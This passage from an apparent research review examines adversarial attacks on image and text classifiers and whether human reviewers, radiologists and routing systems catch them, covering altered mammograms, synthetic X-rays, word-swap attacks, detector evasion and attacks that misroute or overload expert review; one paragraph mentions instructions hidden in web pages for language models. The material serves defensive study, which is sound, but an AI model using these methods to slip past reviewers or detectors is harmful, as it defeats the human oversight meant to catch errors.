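A length of 30 therefore amounts to changing every value by about 8% of the brightness range, or 20 steps out of 255. On a demonstration website, Gaziv and colleagues note that research on attacks typically stays at a length of 3 or less, and that two natural photographs are usually about 130 apart. So 30 is large for an attack but still far smaller than the usual difference between two photographs. People can still recognise objects covered by random noise of this length.

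In attacks meant only to remove the original category, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the starting photograph. In attacks meant to produce a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% from guessing. Perturbations of the same size computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, up to the same size, did not work either. The choice of starting picture mattered less. People chose the target category 55% of the time when the starting picture was an arbitrary one from the internet and 70% when it was pure noise.

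These were real misidentifications, since the right label was on the screen and people chose another. But the nine buttons included no "none of these" or "cannot tell" option, so a participant who saw a dog with strangely frog-like skin had to choose one animal. Gaziv and colleagues also adjusted the percentages to allow for people who pressed buttons at random. People were still less sensitive than the robust models, and it took a perturbation about twice as large to disrupt their answers as much.

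Later work has mostly examined what else such perturbations can do. *L-WISE* (2024) reverses the method, strengthening the true category in an image so that people learning to tell unfamiliar categories apart can see the differences more easily. This might help reviewers too, but only if the computer already has the right label. If the label is wrong, the enhancement could help persuade the reviewer of the error. *L-WISE* also raises the concern that an enhanced image may contain "hallucinated" features that the camera never recorded.

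Other experiments measure brain activity. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, DiCarlo and colleagues subtly changed what a non-human primate saw to push activity in a high-level visual area towards patterns chosen in advance. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares robust and ordinary networks as models of human brain recordings, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The image changes were small enough that people in a pilot test did not notice them. Only the robust networks responded to these changes in ways that resembled the brain's coding. Neither result shows how a person would label the altered images.

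*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) examines how people label images. The researchers guided an image generator to produce handwritten digits on the border between two of a network's categories, such as 3 and 5. They showed 19,952 of these digits to 246 people, who gave 123,000 answers and often disagreed with one another. For a review system, disagreement between reviewers is a milder problem than a shared mistake, because it shows that the case is doubtful.

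Reznik and colleagues, who used images that robust models and people respond to differently, point out that an attack on a model can also fool people when model and human perception overlap only in part. These results therefore don't show that robust models process images as people do.

### When an altered image no longer fits its label

If most people call an altered image of a dog a frog, it is unclear whether a model that does the same has made a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues encountered this problem while studying how far larger models and more training images could raise accuracy under attack beyond the 74% their best model achieved.

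They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated images and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. For training images of perfect quality it has this form:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. This remaining error corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%, which the formula predicts this kind of training could not exceed with any amount of computing power.

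To find out what caused the ceiling, the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images, out of 10,000, that their best model had misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, each labelled the images and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, some of which they had also misread.

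The estimate of about 90% for people, more exactly 90.46%, comes from combining this result with an assumption. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model had got right:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 0.637 \times 2{,}629}{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

The true figure is lower if people would have misread some of those 7,371 images. The attack also searched for the model's weaknesses rather than the three viewers', so the figure does not show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

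The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four viewers, one of which was GPT-4, named the original object, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, which the team calls deceptive, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, they might all see a deer in an altered picture of a horse. The rest of the invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

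If an altered image also looks like a deer to people, a model that answers "deer" may be right, just as it may be right to answer "8" when an attacker has redrawn a 3 as an 8. A benchmark that relies on people's judgement to justify its labels needs another source of truth before it can treat that judgement as mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by using unhurried viewers' judgements to identify hurried viewers' mistakes. They noted that anyone who wants to fool unhurried viewers will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

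The photographer may know that a horse stood in the field, but a content moderator usually has only the picture. Human labels become less reliable as an image is altered more, with no fixed threshold at which they stop being reliable.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test. Their best model then scores 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. But three viewers from one research team cannot settle which images are invalid. The close match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but could be partly luck, since one is an extrapolation well beyond any model yet trained and the other depends on a handful of people. The images were all only 32 pixels across, so viewers had little to go on even before the attack.

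### What would count as an adversarial example for people

Wichmann and Geirhos hold that nobody has yet shown a proper adversarial example for human vision, and they doubt that one exists. They use the same definition that researchers use for machines, which requires that an attacker can start from any image the viewer classifies correctly and produce a chosen wrong answer with a change below a small limit. An ordinary network is easy to fool in this way. Changing each value by at most 1% of the brightness range is enough to make it classify a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of that size will ever make a person see a crocodile. They call this the crocodile conjecture and say they would love to be proved wrong.

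They would accept a test in which people look directly at the altered banana images for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Images that are hard to read in the first place do not count. Ambiguous drawings and optical illusions do not count either, because they work only with particular pictures, whereas an attack on a network works on almost any picture.

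By this standard, Wichmann and Geirhos reject the common interpretation of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. Viewers had so little time that only about 75% of their answers were correct to begin with, the categories came in similar pairs, and the images extended well beyond the centre of gaze. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect, but they don't consider the results evidence about normal object recognition.

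| Experiment | Change to each colour value | Viewing time | Choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 12.5% of the range | 63–71 ms, then masking patterns | Two similar categories | Somewhat more errors |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Up to 0.8% at the smallest budget | No limit | Two copies of one photograph | 52% chose the attacker's copy |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 8% if spread evenly | 200 ms | Nine animals | 60% chose the attacker's animal |
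| Test proposed by Wichmann and Geirhos | Up to 1% | At least 100–200 ms | Two unrelated categories | They predict failure |

These experiments do not refute the conjecture. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest change is within the 1% limit, but it shifted a preference and did not make people misidentify anything. Gaziv and colleagues made people misidentify animals under viewing conditions close to those in the proposed test, but their change was nearly eight times the permitted size.

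Wichmann and Geirhos argue that tiny changes to an image are unlikely to mislead people, because people recognise objects largely by their shape and a tiny change cannot alter an outline. This argument is convincing when changes are limited to 1%, but much weaker at 8%, where an attack has room to add edges and textures.

The failure to find such images is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can search a person's visual system as thoroughly as a network's. The definition is also so demanding that some machines don't meet it. The best robust ImageNet models still classify around 60% of photographs correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by 1.6%, so the attacker cannot make them classify every photograph as anything he chooses, yet few people would call those models safe. A real attacker also has no reason to stop at 1% if a larger change gets past the reviewer.

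### What makes a reviewer more or less vulnerable

Looking for longer than a glance protects reviewers from most of the effects of attacks on ordinary networks, but it may help less against attacks on robust models. Gaziv and colleagues found that varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people misread the images. A careful reviewer would look for much longer, but Bartoldson and colleagues warn that people may not categorise such images correctly even with extra time.

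Resolution matters because a small picture contains little evidence to weigh against the perturbation. A moderator who works from thumbnails has much the same problem as the people who labelled the CIFAR-10 images, and should open the full-size file before deciding. This is only a partial remedy, because the images that misled most of Gaziv and colleagues' participants had 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10.

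Veerabadran and colleagues found that the bias grew steadily as the size of the change increased from 2 steps to 16. Researchers can enforce a limit on that size, called a perturbation budget, because they have the original photograph. A reviewer normally receives only the altered version, and so cannot measure how much it was changed or enforce a limit.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Among Gaziv and colleagues' models, a robust model with a training budget of 3 worked best for misleading people, a lightly trained robust model worked less well, and the ordinary model was useless. Veerabadran and colleagues found a smaller difference between two types of ordinary network. People more often preferred the copies made with a self-attention network, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, over those made with a convolutional network, which builds up its answer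 from small neighbouring areas. The self-attention network relied somewhat more on shape, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

Combining a robust model with a human reviewer therefore involves a trade-off. The robust model makes fewer mistakes under attack, but an attacker who wants to beat it has to compute the change on that model or a similar one, and such changes are the most likely to mislead the reviewer too. Of the 2,629 altered images that beat Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, about 280 led most of the human viewers to the same wrong answer. A reviewer like them would probably have confirmed roughly one in nine of the model's errors.

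## How well people notice that an input has been altered

A reviewer who misreads an altered image can still stop the attack by noticing the alteration. Noticing tampering is a separate task from reading the image correctly. A clerk may see that someone has scratched out a figure on a cheque without knowing what it was. A clerk may also read a speckled 4 correctly but take the specks for dust on the scanner.

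Whether a radiologist needs to notice that a scan has been altered depends on the attack. If the perturbation leaves the scan's medical content unchanged, the radiologist can overrule the model without suspecting tampering. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that experts may easily catch such attacks because the model's answer contradicts what the scan plainly shows. If the attacker removes a tumour from the scan, however, the model reports no cancer and the scan shows none, although the patient still has the tumour. Searching the scan more carefully for the tumour will not help, so the radiologist has to notice the alteration itself.

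### Reviews with swapped words

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so most attacks on text replace words with others of similar meaning until the model changes its answer. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine such attacks on language models that classify film and service reviews as positive or negative. They then measured both tasks on the same altered texts.

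In an online questionnaire, 378 adults each read five altered and five original reviews of up to 50 words, one at a time. They marked each review as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they chose "altered", they also marked the words they suspected. Participants correctly identified the sentiment of 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. They marked 60.33% of the altered reviews as altered, but also 21.43% of the originals.

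The results varied a good deal between attacks. The table shows five of the nine.

| Attack | Right label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

These figures are enough to show that the same person can succeed at one task and fail at the other. For FGA, even if everyone who suspected a text had also labelled it correctly, some correct labels would be left over:

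$$P(\text{right label, no suspicion}) \ge 84.2\% - 46.5\% = 37.7\%$$

Participants understood the review but missed the tampering in at least three in eight readings. With PSO, they suspected the text but labelled it wrongly in at least 5% of readings. With BAE, they were close to guessing on both questions, probably because its word swaps often changed what the review said.

Participants were not very good at finding the changes. In the texts they suspected had been altered, they marked 45.28% of the changed words without being told how many there were. In a later part of the questionnaire, where they knew the number, they found 52.38%.

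Unclear meaning aroused the most suspicion. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". They suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar mistakes, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they thought of bad grammar as a human failing. Swapping more words also raised suspicion but did not change how often people gave the right label. Native speakers had no advantage over people who had learned English to a professional level.

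Dyrmishi and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that existing attacks on text are impractical wherever a person checks the result. Their participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, but still let about 40% of the altered ones through and doubted one in five genuine reviews. A 40% success rate would be enough for a spammer who sends out a thousand messages.

Suspicious readers make an attacker's job harder. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) mixed real sentences from film reviews with sentences that TextFooler had altered, and judges told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then restricted the attack to closer synonyms and rejected any swap that introduced a grammar mistake. The judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 86.6%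 of sentences to 10.6%. An attacker who has to get past a reader therefore has far fewer usable sentences, though one in ten may be enough for someone who can choose among many.

Some word swaps read quite naturally. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the PSO attack changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the deepest", and the model's classification switched from negative to positive. People who read the altered review still rated it as very negative, and gave it 4.3 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. The attack fooled the model on all 170 reviews in the experiment. When it left the sentiment intact, it lowered the average naturalness rating by only 0.17 points.

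Yet PSO was the attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected most often. Two differences between the studies probably explain this. Mozes and colleagues asked participants how natural a review sounded, not whether someone had altered it, so participants had less reason to look for tampering. Their attack also changed only about 5% of the words in those reviews on average, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of the words changed. An attacker would prefer to change few words and to have readers who don't suspect tampering.

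None of these percentages apply to instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for a language model to follow. Unlike a swapped word, an instruction in white letters on a white background, or in a part of the file that the screen doesn't show, is invisible to a person reading the page normally. The reviewer would need to see the same raw text as the model. Even then, finding one planted sentence in a long document is a different task from judging a 50-word review.

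### Recoloured and regenerated photographs

An attacker who ignores the limit on pixel changes can recolour a wall in a photograph or have an image generator redraw the background. Researchers often describe such changes as imperceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested that claim for six attacks, with 346 online participants in total.

Each participant rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered photographs had all fooled a robust ImageNet model. Of the six attacks used, three changed colours and three used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

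| Attack | Photographs on which it fooled the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv: shifts all the colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv: recolours some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF: gives regions colours typical of such objects | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack: mostly changes edges in the background | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP: sharpens edges and deforms the background | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
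| ACA: redraws the whole picture | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The team counted an attack as invisible only if there was evidence that the two averages lay within 0.2 points of each other. Finding no significant difference was not enough, because a small or careless sample could produce the same result. No attack met this standard, and even AdvPP, the hardest to spot, had a gap of 1.1 points.

AdvPP also made people less sure about the real photographs, which they rated 0.59 on average, compared with about 1 in most of the other experiments. Participants took longer too, around 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19. A convincing fake therefore makes people doubt genuine pictures, even when they catch the fake.

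An ordinary reviewer might notice fewer alterations than these participants did. The participants knew to look for alterations, and Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a colour-blindness test or could not pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Between 14 and 28 people per experiment failed the second check. The attacks targeted a robust model, which may have required more obvious changes than an ordinary model would. The study did not include perturbations within a small pixel budget, so its results don't show how often people notice those.

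Testing one attack this way with 50 participants costs about £215 ($293), including payment for people who fail the checks, and produces 5,000 ratings at about six cents each. The team also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, which could rate nearly 3,000 pictures for about $4.90. It placed 95.8% of the real photographs on the "real" side of the scale. For each of four attacks, it placed at least 88.7% of the altered pictures on the "modified" side, but it did so for only 61.4% of those from ACA and 29.5% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect.

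### Mammograms with cancer inserted or removed

Experts who look at one kind of image every day might be better at noticing alterations than online volunteers. Zhou and colleagues tested this with breast radiologists and altered mammograms.

The study used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. The researchers first trained a network to tell scans with cancer from scans without it. The network was moderately good, correctly classifying 44 of the 74 test scans with cancer and 319 of the 364 without.

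Next the team trained two image generators, one to insert cancerous-looking tissue into healthy scans and one to remove it from scans with cancer. Each generator was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from real scans. The team then altered the 363 scans that the diagnostic model had classified correctly. Removing cancer changed the model's classification of 42 of 44 scans, and inserting it changed 209 of 319, for a total of 251 (69.1%).

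Here, "fooled" mostly means that the model correctly reported what the altered scan showed, which was wrong about the patient. A radiologist who trusted the scan could easily make the same mistake, as viewers did with the images in the previous section that also mislead people. But Zhou and colleagues asked the radiologists only to label each scan as real, not real, or impossible to tell, without giving a diagnosis. The experiment therefore measures how well experts notice tampering, not how often it would have misled them.

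Five radiologists took part, with experience in breast imaging ranging from 14 years to less than one. They worked alone through five sessions and could not go back to earlier images:

- In session 1 they looked at 100 real scans and knew that they were real, to get used to the reduced image size.
- In session 2 they judged 100 more scans. All were real, but nobody told them so.
- In session 3 they judged 436 scans, about half of them fake.
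- Session 4 was the training. They studied 100 examples, each showing a real scan, its altered version and an image of the difference between them, side by side and without any explanation.
- In session 5 they judged 440 new scans, again about half of them fake.

The table compares sessions 3 and 5, before and after the training.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes recognised, before and after | Real scans recognised, before and after |
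|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, then 30% | 94%, then 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, then 65% | 65%, then 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, then 51% | 100%, then 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, then 70% | 94%, then 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, then 27% | 61%, then 65% |
| Average | 46%, then 49% | 83%, then 78% |

The range of 29% to 71% for fakes is hard to interpret without the last column, because a reader who called every scan fake would catch all of them. A fairer measure subtracts the false alarms:

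$$D = H - F$$

H is the share of fakes the reader recognises, and F is the share of real scans the reader does not accept as real. Someone who guesses scores about 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. Before the training, reader 4 scored 0.65 and reader 5 scored 0.05, hardly better than guessing.

By this measure, the training clearly helped only reader 3, whose score rose from 0.35 to 0.48. Reader 2 became more suspicious, catching more fakes but also rejecting more real scans, and went from 0.16 to 0.14. Reader 1 fell from 0.23 to 0.15, reader 4 stayed the same, and reader 5 did worse than guessing. On average, the five readers judged 64% of scans correctly both before and after the training.

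Zhou and colleagues nevertheless see promise in training, and argue that catching more fakes would justify a few more false alarms. They concede that their training was very simple. Nobody explained what to look for, and the readers could not ask questions. Better training might well do more, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that, because it had only five readers and no untrained comparison group.

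Neither experience nor time spent on each scan predicted how well readers did. Reader 4, who had seven years of experience, was the best of the five and spent about seven seconds on each scan in session 3, while Reader 5 spent about 19. Before the training, it also made little difference whether the generator had added or removed cancer.

Session 2 produced the most worrying result for everyday use. Every scan was genuine, as nearly every hospital scan is, but readers 2 and 4 each accepted only 60% of them and reader 5 accepted 53%. In session 3, when there were fakes to compare them with, reader 4 accepted 94% of the real scans. Radiologists who have never seen a fake may have only a vague idea of what to look for.

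The task differed from ordinary work in ways that could have made fakes either easier or harder to spot. The team had shrunk the scans to roughly half their original width and height, because image generators tend to fail at larger sizes. Two of the readers also judged even smaller versions and were right more often overall, one slightly and the other considerably, so convincing fakes at full size might be harder to catch. On the other hand, the readers had no patient history, and a radiologist who can open last year's mammogram may notice that a tumour is missing.

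### Synthetic chest X-rays

At the time of the mammogram experiment, in 2021, an attacker had to train a special generator on thousands of scans. General-purpose image generators can now produce a chest X-ray showing disease from a written request. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four radiologists could recognise images from two such generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google.

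The team asked each generator for X-rays to match the findings in 320 real reports of an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. The generator worked first from the text alone, and separately from the text plus a healthy X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age, to which it added the disease. The second method is close to what an attacker would do with a real patient's scan.

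The radiologists then judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real X-rays, one at a time. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a healthy X-ray. They recognised synthetic images of a collapsed lung most often, possibly because its fine lines are hard to draw. On the images generated from a healthy X-ray, the radiologists agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, so asking a colleague would not have settled many cases.

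The same radiologists did much better when they had a real X-ray for comparison. Wang and colleagues showed each reader the synthetic X-rays generated from healthy ones that the reader had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The readers identified the synthetic image 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84.4% for Google's, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Individual results ranged from 61.3% to 98.4%. The missed images therefore did contain visible clues. Hospitals rarely have a matching genuine X-ray to put beside a suspect one, though an earlier scan of the same patient might serve some of the same purpose.

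These images were not adversarial examples, because nobody designed them to fool a diagnostic model. Four-fifths of the set was synthetic, a far higher proportion than radiologists see at work. The readers did not know the proportion, but seeing so many synthetic images could have changed how readily they flagged one.

Software is better suited than people to detecting small perturbations. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, changed each pixel of lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans by at most 0.4% of the brightness range, or about one step out of 255, which hardly anyone could see. On the CT scans, this cut a diagnostic network's accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6%. A second network, trained to recognise altered scans, distinguished them from unaltered ones with 100% accuracy for CT and mammograms and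 90.0% for MRI. But this detector was trained on similar attacks on the same diagnostic network, and it was less accurate when the changes were smaller. The attacks targeted only the diagnostic network, so an attacker who also tried to evade the detector might succeed more often.

### What an alarm is worth when tampering is rare

In all these experiments, at least half of the images or texts in the main test were fake or altered. Real tampering is presumably much rarer, so a larger share of the inputs that readers find suspicious would be false alarms.

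Suppose that one image in 1,000 is altered and that a reader catches 71% of altered images, like the best of the five mammogram readers. Suppose also that the reader wrongly flags 10% of real images. The 10% is an assumption for the sake of the example. Among 1,000 images, the reader then raises on average

$$1 \times 0.71 = 0.71 \text{ true alarms} \quad \text{and} \quad 999 \times 0.10 \approx 100 \text{ false ones}$$

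The chance that a flagged image really is altered follows from Bayes' rule. With p for the share of altered images, it is

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F} = \frac{0.00071}{0.00071 + 0.0999} \approx 0.7\%$$

Only about one alarm in 140 would be true, and three altered images in ten would still get through.

The assumed 10% is not unusually harsh. The table repeats the calculation with rates from the experiments, still with one altered item in 1,000.

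| Reader | Altered items caught | Genuine items flagged | False alarms per 1,000 items | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 71% | 10% (assumed) | 100 | 0.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues' reader 4, session 3 | 71% | 6% | 60 | 1.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' four radiologists | 45.0% | 7.6% | 76 | 0.6% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants | 60.33% | 21.43% | 214 | 0.3% |

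Reader 4 rejected 40% of scans when all of them were genuine, a rate that would produce about 400 false alarms per 1,000 scans. If one image in 1,000 were altered, a reader who catches 71% of altered images would have to flag no more than about seven genuine images in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true. None of the experiments had enough genuine images to show that anyone can do that.

These rates also might not hold when fakes are so rare. A reader who expects half of the images to be fake may flag anything odd, but one who has seen only genuine scans for months may stop looking, even without fatigue. That would reduce both false alarms and correct detections.

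Whether false alarms are tolerable, as Zhou and colleagues believe, therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. If each one means calling a patient back for another scan, 100 extra visits are too many to find fewer than one altered image. If it means comparing the file with the copy on the scanner, the false alarms may be acceptable. A larger share of alarms are also correct where tampering is more common. If an insurer has reason to think that one disputed scan in ten is altered, the reader in the example would raise 71 true alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 scans, so 44% of the alarms would be true.

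Wang and colleagues conclude that looking at images is not an adequate safeguard by itself, and recommend keeping records of where each image came from. For instance, a hospital can compute a short code from each file when the scanner produces it, then compute it again before anyone reads the scan. If the file has changed, the codes will differ, even if no radiologist could see the change. A computer can run this check on every image, so nobody has to become suspicious first. The check cannot help a content moderator or an insurer who receives a picture from a stranger with no record of the original, and who may still have to rely on suspicion alone.

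## Choosing which cases go to the expert

An expert can correct a model's mistake only if the system sends them the case, and most systems send experts only a small share of cases. The router, the component that chooses those cases, usually relies on the same input that the model receives. Someone who alters the input to fool the model may therefore also be able to fool the router, in which case the expert never receives the case.

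### Confidence thresholds

The simplest router uses the model's confidence. A classifier can convert its category scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest of these is its confidence. With a threshold of 0.92, the model answers when its confidence is at least that high, and the expert gets the remaining cases.

The theory dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow derived a rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its most probable category has a probability below 1 − d. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while declining equally often.

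Developers can check whether a model's confidence is reliable on ordinary inputs by testing whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but this check does not cover altered inputs. An attack that raises the score of a wrong category also raises the model's confidence in it, and the attacker can keep altering the input after the answer changes until the confidence passes any threshold. The orange curve that a network labelled as a volcano with over 99% confidence would have passed almost any threshold.

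### Detectors of suspicious inputs

A detector is a separate model that gives each input a suspicion score s(x), and the router sends inputs with high scores to the expert. The detector can catch errors that the classifier makes with full confidence. For example, Joel and colleagues' detector recognised every altered CT scan in their test.

An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that gets past both it and the classifier, by making this total as small as possible:

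$$L(x') = -\log f(\text{target} \mid x') + \lambda\, s(x')$$

The first term shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer rises, and the second shrinks as the detector scores the input as less suspicious. The number λ sets the balance between them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks of this general kind against ten published detectors and got past all ten.

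Florian Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection has only a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector doesn't have to know the right label. A classifier and a detector are together safe on an image x up to a budget of e if they accept x and label it correctly, and if for every altered version within e they either raise an alarm or still give the right label.

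Anyone could then build a classifier that needs no alarm and resists attacks of half the size. Given an input z, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If z is an altered version of x, at most e/2 away, the search will succeed because x itself is in range. Any other image it finds is at most e/2 from z and so at most e from x, where every accepted image has the right label.

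The best robust model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table keeps 73.71% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. A detector that kept a system safe on 90% of images at 16/255 would imply a classifier with at least 90% accuracy at 8/255, far above any model in the table. Tramèr found that the published claims for most of the detectors he examined implied a similar jump in robust accuracy, which is a good reason to doubt them. But the implied classifier relies on a search that would take far too long to run, so the theorem leaves open whether fast detectors are easier to find than fast robust classifiers. The theorem also covers only attacks with a distance budget, so it does not apply to an attacker who redraws the whole picture.

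*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds however much an attacker changes the inputs. Its method needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs to classify, some or all of which an attacker may have chosen. It fits a classifier to the training examples, then looks for other classifiers that agree with it on those examples but disagree on many inputs in the batch. It declines to answer where they disagree. With enough data, the method makes few errors on the inputs it answers and declines few ordinary ones.

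The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known family of rules that is simple relative to the number of training examples. Large neural networks are so flexible that the bound would be of little practical use for them. The guarantee of few refusals also applies only to ordinary inputs. The method may decline every input the attacker submits, which keeps the answers accurate but sends all of those inputs to the expert.

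### Comparing the model with the expert

A threshold or a detector can flag a case as difficult or odd whether or not the expert would do better than the model. Learning to defer accounts for this by training the router on the errors of both the model and the experts.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, set out the usual cost rule. Each agent j that could decide the case has a cost, which is its error plus a fee for consulting it. In the notation used here, agent 0 is the model, agents 1 to J are the experts, and a wrong answer costs 1. The deferral loss is

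$$\ell(r; x, y) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} c_j(x, y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = j]$$

The term in square brackets is 1 if the router r picks agent j and 0 otherwise, so only the chosen agent's cost counts towards the total. Nobody knows in advance which agent will be right about a new input, so the best router picks the agent with the lowest expected cost for that input.

Suppose that the model is right about a case with probability 0.90 and the expert with probability 0.95, and that a consultation costs as much as 0.03 of an error. The expected costs are

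$$\text{model: } 1 - 0.90 = 0.10 \qquad \text{expert: } (1 - 0.95) + 0.03 = 0.08$$

The router defers a case to the expert when the model's apparent chance of error, which is one minus its stated confidence, is high enough. If an attack makes the model give a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.99, the apparent chance of error falls to 0.01, so the router keeps the case and the expert never sees the error. An attacker can also take a harmless picture that the model would have handled well and lower its confidence to 0.60. The apparent chance of error is then 0.40, and the expert gets a case that nobody needed to review.

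The break-even point in this example is a confidence of 0.92, the same as the threshold above. A fixed threshold works like the cost rule for an expert who is equally accurate on all cases. If the expert is right on 99% of mammograms but only 80% of brain scans, the break-even points are 0.96 and 0.77, and a single threshold would send the expert too few mammograms or too many brain scans.

With several experts, the router also has to learn which cases each one is good at. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that common training methods teach this badly. In one method, a training example that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training, so the router learns mostly from easy cases. A proposed remedy rewards only one correct expert per example and lowers the other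 correct experts' scores, which can stop the router from choosing a specialist who is rarely needed. The paper's experiments involved no attacks, but a reviewer who is unusually good at altered images would be such a specialist, because ordinary training data contain few cases that need that skill.

### Attacks that misdirect the router

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied attacks on the router itself. In a two-stage system, developers train the model first and the experts already have their skills, so only the router still needs training.

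A computer cannot train the router on the deferral loss directly, because that loss jumps when the choice changes and gives no hint of which way to adjust the weights. Developers use a smooth substitute:

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \tau_j\, \Phi(r, x, j)$$

Φ(r, x, j) is small when the router strongly prefers agent j, and the weight τ_j is the total cost of all the other agents. If the model is wrong about a training image and the only expert is right and charges a fee of 0.03, the expert's weight is the model's cost of 1, and the model's weight is the expert's cost of 0.03. The router can then make S small only by preferring the expert.

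In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an altered image within the budget that maximises S. This pushes the router away from agents who would do well and towards those who would do badly. To do this, the attacker has to know or guess which agents will be right.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an agent t and makes Φ(r, x', t) as small as possible, so that the router sends the case to t. The attacker doesn't need to know which agent is right. They might pick a reviewer known to be weak, or pick the model so that no person sees the case. Montreuil and colleagues also describe a financial motive. If a medical system pays specialists for each case, someone working with a dishonest specialist could alter scans so that the router sends that specialist more of them.

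The same method can overload an expert. Suppose moderators can review 200 pictures a day, and the router normally sends them about that many. An attacker uploads another 800 harmless pictures, altered so that the router defers them all. The moderators can now review only one in five of the pictures sent to them. If the system lets the model decide the rest, a harmful picture in the queue has a four-in-five chance of escaping review, even though the router correctly sent it to the moderators.

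### Training the router on worst-case perturbations

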